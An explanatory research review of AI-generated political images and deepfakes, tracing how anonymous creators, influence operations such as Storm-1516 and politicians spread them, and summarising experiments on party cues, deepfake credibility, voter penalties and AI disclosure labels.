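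Threat reports such as OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) are designed to cover only covert operations, so they leave out politicians and parties that post deepfakes on their own accounts. Neither these reports nor a review of Trump's feed can show whether trolls or politicians spread more AI-generated images, because each covers only one group. The IPIE database included both groups and attributed 20% of its incidents to foreign actors.

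### From an unknown maker to a famous poster

Many of the AI images that politicians share come from people unknown to the public. The best-documented supplier is the Dilley Meme Team, a mostly pseudonymous group of Trump supporters led by the podcaster Brenden Dilley. The group made "God Made Trump", a video narrated by what sounds like an AI imitation of Paul Harvey, a radio broadcaster who died in 2009. Trump's Truth Social account reposted it in early January 2024, according to Snopes. News organisations then covered the post, and one reader who wrote to Snopes had first seen the video on CNN.

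Winstanley and Kaplan, in *On Truth Social, Trump gives official announcements and shares AI slop*, cite a New York Times finding that Trump posted the team's videos at least two dozen times between March and December 2023, though some may not have used AI. His Truth Social and Instagram accounts together had more than 30 million followers. He was still sharing the team's memes in September 2025, when Dilley celebrated on his podcast that they had appeared on "President 47's page".

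Politicians can also blame an unknown maker for what they post. In May 2024 Trump's account posted a video with a mock headline about a "unified Reich". His campaign said that a "random account" had made the video and that the staff member who posted it had missed the words. BBC's *The pro-Trump 'meme team' behind video referencing 'Reich'* traced it to Dilley's group, and *Unhinged MAGA meme team apparently behind Trump's unified Reich video* (Gogarty, 2024) reports that the group had ties to the campaign. The video may not have involved AI, but Trump gave much the same excuse for an AI portrait of himself as pope.

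The video of Trump dumping faeces on protesters from a fighter jet took a similar route. According to The Daily Beast's *Troll who created Trump's racist Obama video was behind another viral outrage*, a pseudonymous creator called Xerias claims to have made both this video and a racist one about Barack Obama that Trump also posted. Xerias has accounts on five platforms, including Truth Social, and posts AI videos that mock left-wing politicians and celebrities.

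A politician can also change what an image means by posting it. In February 2025 Trump posted an AI video of Gaza as a luxury resort with a golden statue of himself. Its creator, the Los Angeles film-maker Solo Avital, told the Guardian that he had intended it as satire. But Trump posted it while he was proposing that the United States take over Gaza, and many viewers understandably took it as an advertisement for the plan.

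Covert operations have used the same route, and one example is Overload's successful video about American foreign aid. It imitated a report from the entertainment channel E! News and falsely claimed that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had paid Hollywood stars millions of dollars to visit Ukraine. The stages were roughly these:

1. Fake videos about USAID began to circulate on X and Bluesky on 3 February 2025, according to The Insider's *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk*.
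2. On 5 February "I Meme Therefore I Am", a popular conservative account on X, posted the claim, as MEAWW's *Did USAID pay Hollywood celebs like Angelina Jolie and Ben Stiller* recounts.
3. Elon Musk shared the video with his more than 216 million followers, and Donald Trump Jr. reposted it later, according to Meduza's *Elon Musk and Trump Jr. repost fake E! News video about USAID* (2025).
4. E! News denied any involvement, and the actor Ben Stiller said that he had paid for his own trip.

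Early reports put the video at about four million views. The Insider later counted more than 13 million, plus 12 million for a thread summarising it, and called the video the operation's biggest success to date. Nobody has shown how many of these views came from Musk's post. Cybersecurity Help credits "conspiracy accounts" with spreading the video, so it may have had a large audience before he saw it.

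The example has other weaknesses. Overload often clones voices with AI, but no investigator has established that it did so here. BBC's *False video claims Hollywood stars were paid by USAID to visit Ukraine* says only that the video has the "hallmarks" of a Russian operation. Trump Jr. held no office, and Musk is a borderline case.

An earlier Storm-1516 story did reach elected politicians. In November 2023 the operation claimed that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen military aid. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated the claim in public as a reason to oppose more aid, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene shared the story. Vance didn't need to post an image to spread it. A search of politicians' feeds for AI media would miss cases like this, where a politician repeats a story without the fabricated evidence behind it.

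Such cases seem to be uncommon. Storm-1516 has produced more than 190 stories, and EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* notes that Western politicians "sometimes" repeat them, "unwittingly or opportunistically". Most of the stories' hundreds of millions of views probably came from the anonymous accounts and influencers the operation normally uses.

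### Politicians behind anonymous accounts

Politicians can also spread images through anonymous pages, as two Dutch MPs from the PVV did when they secretly ran the page that attacked Frans Timmermans.

Governments do this on a larger scale. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* describes a network of fake X accounts that targeted politicians and users in the United States and Canada. Meta and OpenAI attributed it to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, and journalists later found that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for the campaign. More than 100 accounts in a related operation had lifelike AI-generated profile pictures. One of the Chinese operations OpenAI exposed apparently belonged to a private company working for provincial governments.

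The sponsors of other campaigns are unknown. During protests in Kenya in 2024, anonymous accounts posted AI images of young protesters with Russian flags and of same-sex couples kissing to discredit the movement. DFRLab does not identify who ran the campaign, so someone in Kenyan politics could have been behind it.

### Two sources or two stages

"Elites or trolls" combines two questions: who is behind an image and who spreads it. The answers can differ, which gives four possible combinations.

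| | Anonymous accounts spread it | Politicians or parties spread it openly |
|---|---|---|
| Private or unknown maker | War-news channels on YouTube | "God Made Trump"; fighter-jet video; "Trump Gaza" |
| Politician, party or government behind it | PVV members' page; STOIC network; Storm-1516 | Spanish People's Party's false confessions; Republican Senate committee's Talarico video |

Only the top-right group fits a two-stage process in which unknown people make the images and politicians give them an audience. That process describes many of Trump's best-known AI posts better than a choice between politicians and trolls does. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told DW that Trump shares AI content for the same reason as many right-wing trolls, "to contribute to the 'meme-ification' of politics". If so, it isn't surprising that trolls make images he wants to post.

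The other groups don't fit this pattern. The Spanish party and the Republican committee published their own material, so they didn't need trolls. The YouTube channels and Storm-1516 reached millions of people mostly without politicians' help. Storm-1516 is the strongest evidence against the claim that politicians are the main channel, because its material is political, deceptive and widely seen.

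Nobody knows how common each combination is. Researchers could start with PolitiFact's list of 36 AI posts by Trump, search for the earliest copy of each and record how many views it had before he posted it. That would show how many of the images came from other people, and whether he made obscure images famous or mostly shared ones that were already popular.

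## Experiments on how politicians' cues move opinion

When a president reposts an obscure image, many more people see it. He may also change how they react to it, because people often take their opinions from politicians they already trust. Political scientists have studied this effect for decades, mostly with policy positions and factual claims in plain text. Their experiments are the best available guide to whose AI images are likely to change beliefs, but applying them to images requires several assumptions.

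### From a message to an opinion

The most influential theory is the receive-accept-sample model from John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a one-page summary, lists its four axioms:

1. **Reception:** the more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to come across and understand political messages about it.
2. **Resistance:** people tend to reject arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
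3. **Accessibility:** the more recently someone has thought about a consideration, the more easily it comes to mind.
4. **Response:** people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.

The AI video of Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero makes a false claim about free healthcare for illegal immigrants. Someone who ignores politics probably never sees it. A well-informed Democrat sees it, knows it comes from Trump and rejects the claim, while a well-informed Republican accepts it. The most persuadable Democrat follows the news a little and hears the claim without learning where it came from.

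In this model, a politician's name therefore reassures supporters and warns opponents. An anonymous post gives opponents no such warning, and a fake news report like those of Storm-1516 uses the name of a source that people on both sides may trust.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller reviews the evidence for his model. One of the best cases is the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. This split is hard to explain if liberals were thinking for themselves. Zaller argues that the loud pro-war message reached both groups, but the newer antiwar message reached mainly the best informed. He also points to the budget deficit, which worried Democrats more than Republicans under George W. Bush and the reverse under Barack Obama. The gap was widest among people who knew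 the most about politics.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz compares the same citizens' views at different times to test whether voters choose politicians who share their positions or adopt the positions of politicians they already like. Zaller calls the book perhaps the most ironclad evidence to date that presidents and candidates can get ordinary partisans to adopt their views on major issues. But Lenz also found that these adopted opinions had little influence on how people voted, though Zaller cautions that this result covers only a few cases over short periods.

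*Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a news article about Lenz's book, reports his finding that voters in presidential elections judged candidates mainly on performance. If so, an AI image that makes an opponent look corrupt or incompetent could affect votes more than one that promotes a policy. The Spanish People's Party's false confessions were an attack of this kind. Lenz didn't study fabricated evidence about candidates, so this is only a plausible extension of his result.

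### Shortcut or loyalty

Researchers disagree about why people follow politicians' cues. One explanation is that voters use party labels as a shortcut. Few have time to study a pension bill, and they can reasonably assume that a party they usually agree with has chosen a position they would like. The rival explanation, motivated reasoning, is that people want their own side to be right and interpret the facts accordingly.

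| | Shortcut | Defence of one's side |
|---|---|---|
| Who should follow cues most | People who know little about the issue | People with the strongest party loyalty |
| Effect of clear information about the policy | People rely less on the cue | People reinterpret the information to fit the cue |
| Effect of thinking harder | People rely less on the cue | Little change, or better excuses for following it |

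Both explanations predict that Democrats will be more sceptical of a claim if it comes from Trump. A Democrat might think that Trump is often wrong, or might hate to concede that he is right. An experiment that only adds or removes his name can't distinguish between the two.

Some recent evidence fits each explanation. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, as the shortcut explanation predicts. Encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect. That fits motivated reasoning better, although people who think harder without new facts may have only their party's position to go on. Chong and Mullinix add in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* that details make the most difference when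 a policy would otherwise be hard to place on the left or the right.

### How far a cue moves people

The classic experiment is Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). In the first of its four studies, 48 liberal and 31 conservative students read an invented newspaper report about a welfare policy, which was either more generous or harsher than any real American programme. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy, and the other half read the reverse.

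On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals' average support was 5.46 when Democrats backed the policy and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives' average was 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Neither group preferred the version closer to its own ideology. The students attributed their views to the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government, and rated the typical party member's beliefs as the least important influence.

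These differences are very large, but the study's design made large differences more likely. Cohen recruited students with strong political identities, and the reports also quoted politicians' arguments for and against the policy. The quotations changed along with the party labels, so some of the effect may come from the arguments rather than the labels.

John Bullock repeated the comparison with a broader public and much more information about the policy. Ten of the 16 paragraphs in his invented article described changes to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The online appendix to his *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (2011) gives the results of several experiments as percentages of the full length of the answer scale. Reversing the parties' positions moved the opinions of Cohen's students by 25–43%, depending on the study, but those of Bullock's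 participants by only 9–11%. Changing the policy itself moved the opinions of Bullock's participants by 21–28%, so the cues didn't stop them from taking in the details.

The appendix also covers an experiment in Denmark by Slothuus and de Vreese, in which party cues moved support for two policies by 13% and 20%. The size of the effect depends on the participants and on how much else they know.

All of these people knew they were taking part in a study. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, avoided this by working with eight Democratic state legislators in the American Midwest, who sent real letters to their constituents. The researchers first surveyed voters on several issues and removed anyone who already agreed with the legislator on all of them. They then randomly chose who would get a letter stating a position the voter did not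 share. About a week later, voters answered what seemed to be an unrelated telephone survey.

In the first experiment, one legislator's letters moved opinion towards his position by 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with no letter. The estimate comes from 395 voters who answered the second survey, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.01 to 0.11.

The second experiment tested whether arguments mattered. Seven other legislators sent one of three letters: a control with no policy position, one with a position and hardly any justification, or one with the same position and a longer justification. The short justification moved opinion by 0.039 and the long one by 0.022. The second effect isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and neither is the difference between the two. Based on the standard errors, the longer justification could have added at most about 0.015 to the effect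 of the short one.

Broockman and Butler conclude that voters often adopt a representative's position without needing a reason. Many recipients of the legislators' letters may not have read the arguments in them, but politicians' real audiences don't read everything either. The letters also didn't lower the legislators' approval among voters who had opposed their positions.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Movement, as % of the scale |
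|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 28–79 students per study | Parties swapped positions | 25–43% |
| Bullock | 2,473 and 3,713 US adults | Parties swapped positions | 9–11% |
| Slothuus and de Vreese | 925 Danish adults | Party positions | 13% and 20% |
| Broockman and Butler, first experiment | 395 voters | Letter with a position, or no letter | 6% |
| Broockman and Butler, second experiment | Just over 1,000 voters | Position added to a letter | 4% (short case), 2% (long case) |

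The rows are not quite comparable, because swapping two parties' positions changes a cue in favour into a cue against, while the letters only added a cue in favour. If a cue against had an equal and opposite effect, a swap using the short letters would have moved opinion by about 8–12%, close to Bullock's result.

The letter figures are also averages that include people who threw the letter away. In the first experiment, just over 50% of people who were sent a letter remembered getting something from the legislator, compared with 20% of those who weren't sent one. If the letter moved only the extra 30%, it moved them by about a fifth of the scale. Social media posts have the same problem, since a view count includes everyone who scrolled past.

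Daniel Butler expected better-known politicians, such as a president, to have larger effects, according to Washington University's *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014). That may be right for a president's supporters, but voters feel much more strongly about presidents than about state legislators, so more of them could also react against the message.

### Trump as the source

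Donald Trump is an unusually good subject for these experiments because he has supported both conservative and liberal policies. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2018), Barber and Pope showed people real statements he had made of both kinds. Many Republicans followed him even when his position was liberal, so they weren't following him only because he agreed with their conservative principles. The most likely to follow him in either direction were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics.

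The experiment gives some support to both explanations, because the effect on strong Republicans suggests loyalty and the effect on less knowledgeable people suggests a shortcut. The second effect can be reconciled with Zaller's finding that well-informed people follow cues most. Uninformed people usually miss political messages, but a survey experiment shows the message to everyone. Once they receive it, uninformed people are less likely to notice that a liberal policy conflicts with their conservative leanings. Social media feeds could have a similar effect by showing political posts to people who never looked for them.

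*Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017) tested factual claims instead of policies, so it is more relevant to deceptive images. In November 2015, 1,776 Americans rated four true and four false statements Trump had made while campaigning. Half the participants read, for example, "Donald Trump said that vaccines cause autism," and the other half read only "Vaccines cause autism." Republicans who supported Trump believed the statements more when they carried his name, while Democrats believed them less.

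The researchers then told participants which statements were false. Trump's supporters believed the false statements less but did not change their voting preferences. A second experiment varied whether the correction came from a Democrat, a Republican or a non-partisan source. This made relatively little difference, and the original speaker's credibility mattered more than the corrector's.

For *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same people more than once and showed some of them several statements in which Trump attacked the legitimacy of the 2020 presidential election. Among people who approved of his performance as president, the statements reduced trust in elections and increased belief that the election was rigged. The statements had no measurable effect on support for political violence or on belief in democracy.

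Other research supports this last result. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (Holliday and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that officials' denial of election results makes their constituents express antidemocratic attitudes. Politicians can also increase trust in elections. *Countering Authoritarian Behavior in Democracies* cites an experiment by Clayton and Willer in which Republican politicians' messages defending the 2020 result increased Republican voters' faith in it.

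### Where cues fail or backfire

A politician's cue can drive opponents away. Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012) found that people became more opposed to a policy when they learned that the other party's leader supported it. In *The Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences* (2024), Blatte, Piccoli and Zachem expected Trump's endorsement to lose a general-election candidate more support among Democrats than it gained among Republicans. Their survey experiment found suggestive evidence that the endorsement hurt the candidate overall.

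An image that reaches more people doesn't necessarily persuade more of them, because it can also cause a backlash. Suppose a politician's image moves each supporter four points towards his view and each opponent four points away. If 90% of his followers support him, the average follower moves 3.2 points towards him. If news coverage then shows the image to ten times as many people, evenly split between supporters and opponents, the average opinion in that new audience doesn't change, but the two sides end up eight points further apart. The coverage doesn't help a politician who wants to win over the public, but it may suit one who wants to energise supporters or divide the country.

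Cues are also weaker on issues people care about. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, surveyed the same people twice and found that those who considered an issue important were less likely to change position, especially when the cue went against what their party normally stood for. On abortion, some people have changed parties instead of changing their minds. Zaller cites work by Achen and Bartels that found women were more likely than men to do this, and that women on average knew more about the issue and cared more about it.

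Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that arguments still persuaded partisans who knew their party's leader disagreed. A leader's post therefore doesn't stop supporters from responding to a fact-check, which fits how Trump's supporters responded to corrections in the 2015 experiment.

Finally, politicians choose cues that they expect to succeed. Zaller now thinks he underestimated this in his original book. If a party posts anti-immigration images because its voters already oppose immigration, agreement between the images and the voters' views isn't evidence of influence. Experiments avoid this problem through random assignment, but a study that only compared politicians' AI posts with their followers' opinions would not. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa come closer to solving it outside the laboratory by using two welfare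 reforms in Finland as a natural experiment. They found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms by the parties they favoured.

### From policy statements to AI images

None of these experiments used AI-generated images. How well their results carry over depends on what an image conveys.

Swire and colleagues' results apply most closely to images and videos that imply a false claim, such as the sombrero video or the fake E! News report about American foreign aid. The results suggest that if a politician posted one of these, supporters would find the claim more believable and opponents would find it less believable. Whether people would believe the footage itself is real is a separate question.

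Cohen argues that a group's judgement of something changes how its members understand it, provided it is ambiguous enough to allow more than one reading. His theory fits images with an unclear message, such as the satirical Gaza video that Trump posted. That example is only an anecdote, but a stranger could hardly have turned the satire into a policy announcement by posting it.

The experiments are a much weaker match for pictures such as Trump in papal robes, which make no factual claim and support no policy, so people can't agree or disagree with them as they would with a position on Medicaid. Such a picture might make supporters like Trump more, or make mockery of religion seem more acceptable. Clayton and colleagues' study is the nearest comparison because it concerned norms, but claims that an election was stolen are much more serious than a joke about the papacy.

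A politician's name may add little to a personal attack, because attacking opponents is in character for a politician. In Cohen's experiment, both liberals and conservatives responded better to a policy that seemed out of character for the party backing it. When Republicans supported the policy, for instance, the generous version averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70.

Many images also have an obvious partisan slant, whoever posts them. A Republican who sees a picture of Barack Obama in handcuffs on an anonymous troll's account can already tell which side it comes from, and learning that Trump posted it may not tell him much more. This weakens the assumption that an image has a much larger effect per view when a politician posts it than when a stranger does. An official account should make more difference for a realistic fake with no obvious slant, such as the altered photograph of Nekima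 Levy Armstrong.

Posts also have less room to persuade a politician's followers, because most of them probably hold his positions already. Broockman and Butler tested only positions that each voter didn't already hold, so the average effect of a politician's posts on his followers should be smaller than the letters' effect.

### An experiment on the poster's name

To measure what a politician's name adds, researchers would need to keep an AI image fixed and vary who posts it. Showing the image alone would not be enough, because they also need to know whether the name matters more for a picture than for the same message in words. That requires five groups of participants, assigned at random:

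| | AI image | Same message in words |
|---|---|---|
| Politician's account | Group A | Group C |
| Anonymous account | Group B | Group D |

Group E would see an unrelated post. Comparing A with B would show how a politician's name changes the effect of an image, and comparing C with D would show the same for text. Comparing B with E would show the effect of an anonymous image.

Every version should show the same numbers of followers, likes and shares. Otherwise the politician's post would look more popular, which alone might persuade people. The researchers would need several images of each type, including open fantasies, realistic fakes and invented supporters, so that the result didn't depend on one memorable picture. They should ask about the claim the image implies as well as whether the image is real, and ask again a week later, because in Zaller's model an answer given straight after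 exposure partly reflects whatever the person saw last.

Falsely attributing a post to a politician is an ethical problem, because participants might leave the study believing he posted it. Some of Trump's posts would let researchers avoid this. If Xerias, who says he made the fighter-jet video, also posted it himself, researchers could show some people his post and others Trump's, and both would be genuine. The main drawback is that many Americans have already seen the video, so less famous reposts would work better.

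The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many people in each:

*n* ≈ 16 × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers, which was about 0.41 on a 0–1 scale in the second letter experiment. Detecting an effect of 0.04, the same size as that of the short letters, would take about 1,700 people per group. Supporters and opponents may change their opinions in opposite directions, so each side needs its own five groups, or 17,000 people in all. Testing whether the name matters more for pictures than for words would take about twice as many. Researchers could reduce these numbers by asking for opinions beforehand and showing each person several images.

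The results would give the effect per view of politicians' images (A minus E) and of anonymous ones (B minus E), separately for supporters and opponents. Researchers could then weight each effect by the number of supporters and opponents who see such posts.

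## Experiments and surveys on belief, penalties and labels

Most experiments that do use AI-generated media have not examined the effect of the poster's name. They compare fake videos with the same lies in other forms, and test whether voters punish campaigns that deceive with AI and whether labels help.

### Fake video compared with fake text

Warnings about deepfakes assumed that people would believe a fake video more readily than a fake article. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested this with deepfakes made with industry partners and a professional actor. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, 5,724 Americans scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary in autumn 2020. Depending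 on the group, the feed also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren (as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a sketch by an impersonator), an ordinary attack ad, or nothing false.

The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. If the researchers divided people evenly among the six versions, each group had about 950 people, enough to detect a large gap between video and text but possibly not one of about four points. The video also made people feel worse about Warren, though not significantly more so than the audio, the text or the attack ad.

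Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached a different result with 2,085 participants. Fake videos that tied an innocent politician to a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, while text-only fakes did not.

The two results are hard to fully reconcile. Belief and reputation are different outcomes, but Barari and colleagues also measured feelings about Warren and found no significant advantage for video. Many voters already had firm opinions of Warren by late 2020, so any one story may have been less likely to change them.

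AI makes manipulated videos cheaper to produce, but both studies suggest that it adds little to their persuasiveness. Dan found the same kind of damage whether the video was a deepfake or conventionally edited, and in the Warren experiment a deepfake did no more harm than an attack ad.

PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment with invented stories about real politicians, including Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister. The experiment suggests that amateur deepfakes may not be more convincing than plain text either. The video version also included a headline and text, so the experiment mainly tested what a video adds to an article.

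Plausibility seems to matter more than format. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked people to sort eight news clips into real and fake. The most widely recognised fake, which 89% identified correctly, showed Donald Trump resigning before the election. Only 21% recognised a short fake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan. This suggests that a small change to a routine photograph, such as the tears the White House added to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face, would deceive more people than a party's fake confession of bribery.

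### Damage from fakes that people don't believe

A fake can hurt its target even if few people believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some Americans saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol. Some Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Others watched genuine speeches.

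Participants rated the deepfakes as far less believable than the genuine speeches, yet their opinions of both politicians fell. These are averages, so the drop could have come mostly from a minority who believed the videos. But fact-checks further reduced belief in the videos without repairing the politicians' reputations, which makes that explanation less likely.

That result also conflicts with Dan's, where a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes eliminated it. One possible reason is that participants in Dan's study believed the scandals they were shown. A correction can remove a false belief, but there is less belief to remove when viewers already suspect a fake and just dislike what they saw.

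The damage was greatest among people who had supported the target, because opponents' ratings were already low. A politician therefore gains little by showing a fake of his rival to his own followers. The fake can change many opinions only if it reaches the rival's supporters, who are also the most likely to distrust whoever posted it.

The harm had largely faded within a week. A fake released five weeks before an election, like the Spanish People's Party's false confessions, might have little effect left by polling day unless people kept seeing it. The effect of one released on the last weekend would have no time to fade. In the American sample, a second viewing increased the harm without making the video more believable.

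Campaign ads that nobody thinks are real may work in the same way. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people can recognise an ad as synthetic and still feel worse about the person in it. That is plausible, but Hameleers's team used imperfect imitations of real speeches, not caricatures, so their results apply better to the Republican Senate committee's video of James Talarico than to a cartoon of Trump in a fighter jet.

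### Strong disapproval, no penalty for the party

If voters punished politicians for using AI deceptively, the risk of losing support could restrain politicians even without platform rules or laws. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies that tested for such a penalty among more than 7,600 Americans.

The first was a survey of 1,199 people in April 2024. It covered 15 uses of AI in three categories: running the campaign, reaching voters and deceiving them. Each person rated three uses from each category on a seven-point scale. The table shows the share of people who answered above the midpoint for some of these uses.

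| Use of AI | Worries me | Violates campaign norms |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake that attacks an opponent | 72% | 68% |
| Deepfake that promotes the candidate | 72% | 69% |
| Benign deepfake | 56% | 57% |
| Writing campaign material | 63% | 55% |
| Deciding where to use resources | 50% | 48% |

People objected to deceptive self-promotion as much as to deceptive attacks, and most objected even to benign deepfakes. So they didn't distinguish very sharply between harmful uses, such as a forged confession, and benign ones, such as a translated speech.

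The second study was an experiment in June 2024 with 1,985 people. One group read about campaigns that used AI to deceive, two groups read about the other categories, and a control group read nothing. Those who read about deception were more worried and more likely to see a violation of norms and feel a loss of personal control. They did not think significantly worse of either party or of the fairness of elections.

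Their views on AI itself did change. Support for a complete stop to AI development and use was 29% in the control group and 38% among those who read about deception. With about 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that 9-point difference runs from about 3 to 15 points.

The third study tested the penalty directly with 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, some about the same conduct by Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. Supporters of both parties saw their own side's alleged conduct as violating norms, but didn't rate their party any lower. Independents and supporters of the other party didn't rate it significantly lower either. Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore rather than merely too small to detect, found no substantial change in any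 group.

Democrats again became more supportive of a ban, whichever party the text accused. A party that deceives people with AI therefore keeps any advantage it gains, while AI developers and campaigns that use the technology honestly bear some of the consequences. Jungherr and colleagues caution that public support for a ban may not produce one, and cite American gun control, where lasting public concern has not led to legislation.

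The studies are of limited use for judging politicians' posts because participants read a short text about a party's candidates and then rated the party. A voter might think much less of Andrew Cuomo after seeing his campaign's AI video of Zohran Mamdani without changing their view of Democrats in general. A paragraph about deepfakes is also much less vivid than a deepfake followed by several days of news coverage. But a more vivid test would not necessarily show a larger penalty, since supporters might enjoy the video.

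The result may also be specific to a country with two deeply divided parties. An American Republican who disapproves of a deepfake has no other major party with similar policies to switch to, while a Dutch voter can choose among several.

### Penalties for individual candidates

Some evidence suggests that people penalize unknown candidates for using AI. Scott Brennen and his team at New York University showed people ads from invented candidates for county commissions, some with no label and others with the wording that Michigan or Florida requires. Brennen explains in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the labels lowered viewers' ratings of the candidate who had used AI.

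Attack ads produced the clearest result. Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no label, but adding one lowered the attacker's rating without changing the target's. Ratings from the other party were already low, so the penalty came from people in the candidate's own party and people who saw a candidate with no party. Brennen described the effects as "pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed the label.

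The use of an invented candidate probably explains why these results conflict with those of the party studies. Participants knew almost nothing about the candidate except the ad, so a label was a large part of their information, whereas Americans have had years to form an opinion of the Republican Party or of Trump. The penalty should therefore be largest for obscure candidates and smallest for the politicians with the largest audiences. If so, it falls partly on challengers, who used somewhat more AI than incumbents in Gueorguieva and colleagues' data.

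Polls suggest a much bigger penalty than the experiments do. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in May, 44.7% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI to write websites, ads and canvassing scripts, even though the question didn't mention deception. Another 44.3% said this use of AI would make no difference, and 11% said they would be more likely to support the candidate.

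People can tell a pollster that they would punish a candidate without facing any consequences, but doing so in an election may mean helping the other side. The poll also didn't specify the candidate's party, so people could imagine punishing someone they already disliked. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) likewise found an "AI penalty" in the United States and Britain, where people judged political outreach less favourably on five measures if AI was involved. But the participants evaluated the outreach, and Jungherr and colleagues' work shows that people can dislike a practice without turning against the party responsible.

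Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought Ken Paxton took an unnecessary risk by using an AI-generated Talarico in his Senate campaign. She told Axios he would probably have done better to use only the real quotations. The NYU result supports that advice for an unknown candidate, but Paxton was already prominent, so most Texans had other reasons to like or dislike him.

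### What a disclaimer costs

The foundation of the American campaign consultants' trade association has tested disclaimers on a more realistic ad. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the foundation made two versions of an ad for an invented mayoral candidate. Both used the same script, but in one version, AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups saw each version with and without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

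Approval dropped sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the ad that contained no AI. Viewers paid closer attention at that moment and became more sceptical. Larger type reduced trust, but many people missed the disclaimer when the type was small. The association's members have an interest in this finding because they make political ads and would benefit from lighter rules. The word "manipulated" may also have caused some of the drop. Still, the NYU experiment supports this finding.

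Together, these studies show why a campaign might not disclose its use of AI. Candidates lose a little trust when they label an AI ad, and they can avoid that loss by leaving the label off, as long as no one notices. This is consistent with the low disclosure rates in campaigns' ads, but it doesn't prove that campaigns leave labels off for this reason.

Consultants' views on fully AI-generated ads differ by party and depend on disclosure. In a survey described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 20% of Republican consultants thought it ethical to produce an entire ad with AI without telling the public, compared with 11% of Democratic and 6% of nonpartisan consultants. If the public is told, the shares rise to 68%, 56% and 41%.

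### Labels on arguments and on pictures

Labeling something as AI-made does not always change its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an argument by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and gave a third no information about the author.

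The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that increase by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), even though nearly 95% of the people who saw the label believed it. The label also had no significant effect on ratings of accuracy or willingness to share.

The researchers deliberately chose issues on which few people had strong views. They also used logical, evidence-based arguments, which readers can judge without knowing the author. A picture, by contrast, seems to record an event, so people who learn that AI made it lose a reason to think the event happened.

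Labels reduce belief in misleading pictures. For *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw a social media post, with or without a label, containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated the post's claim.

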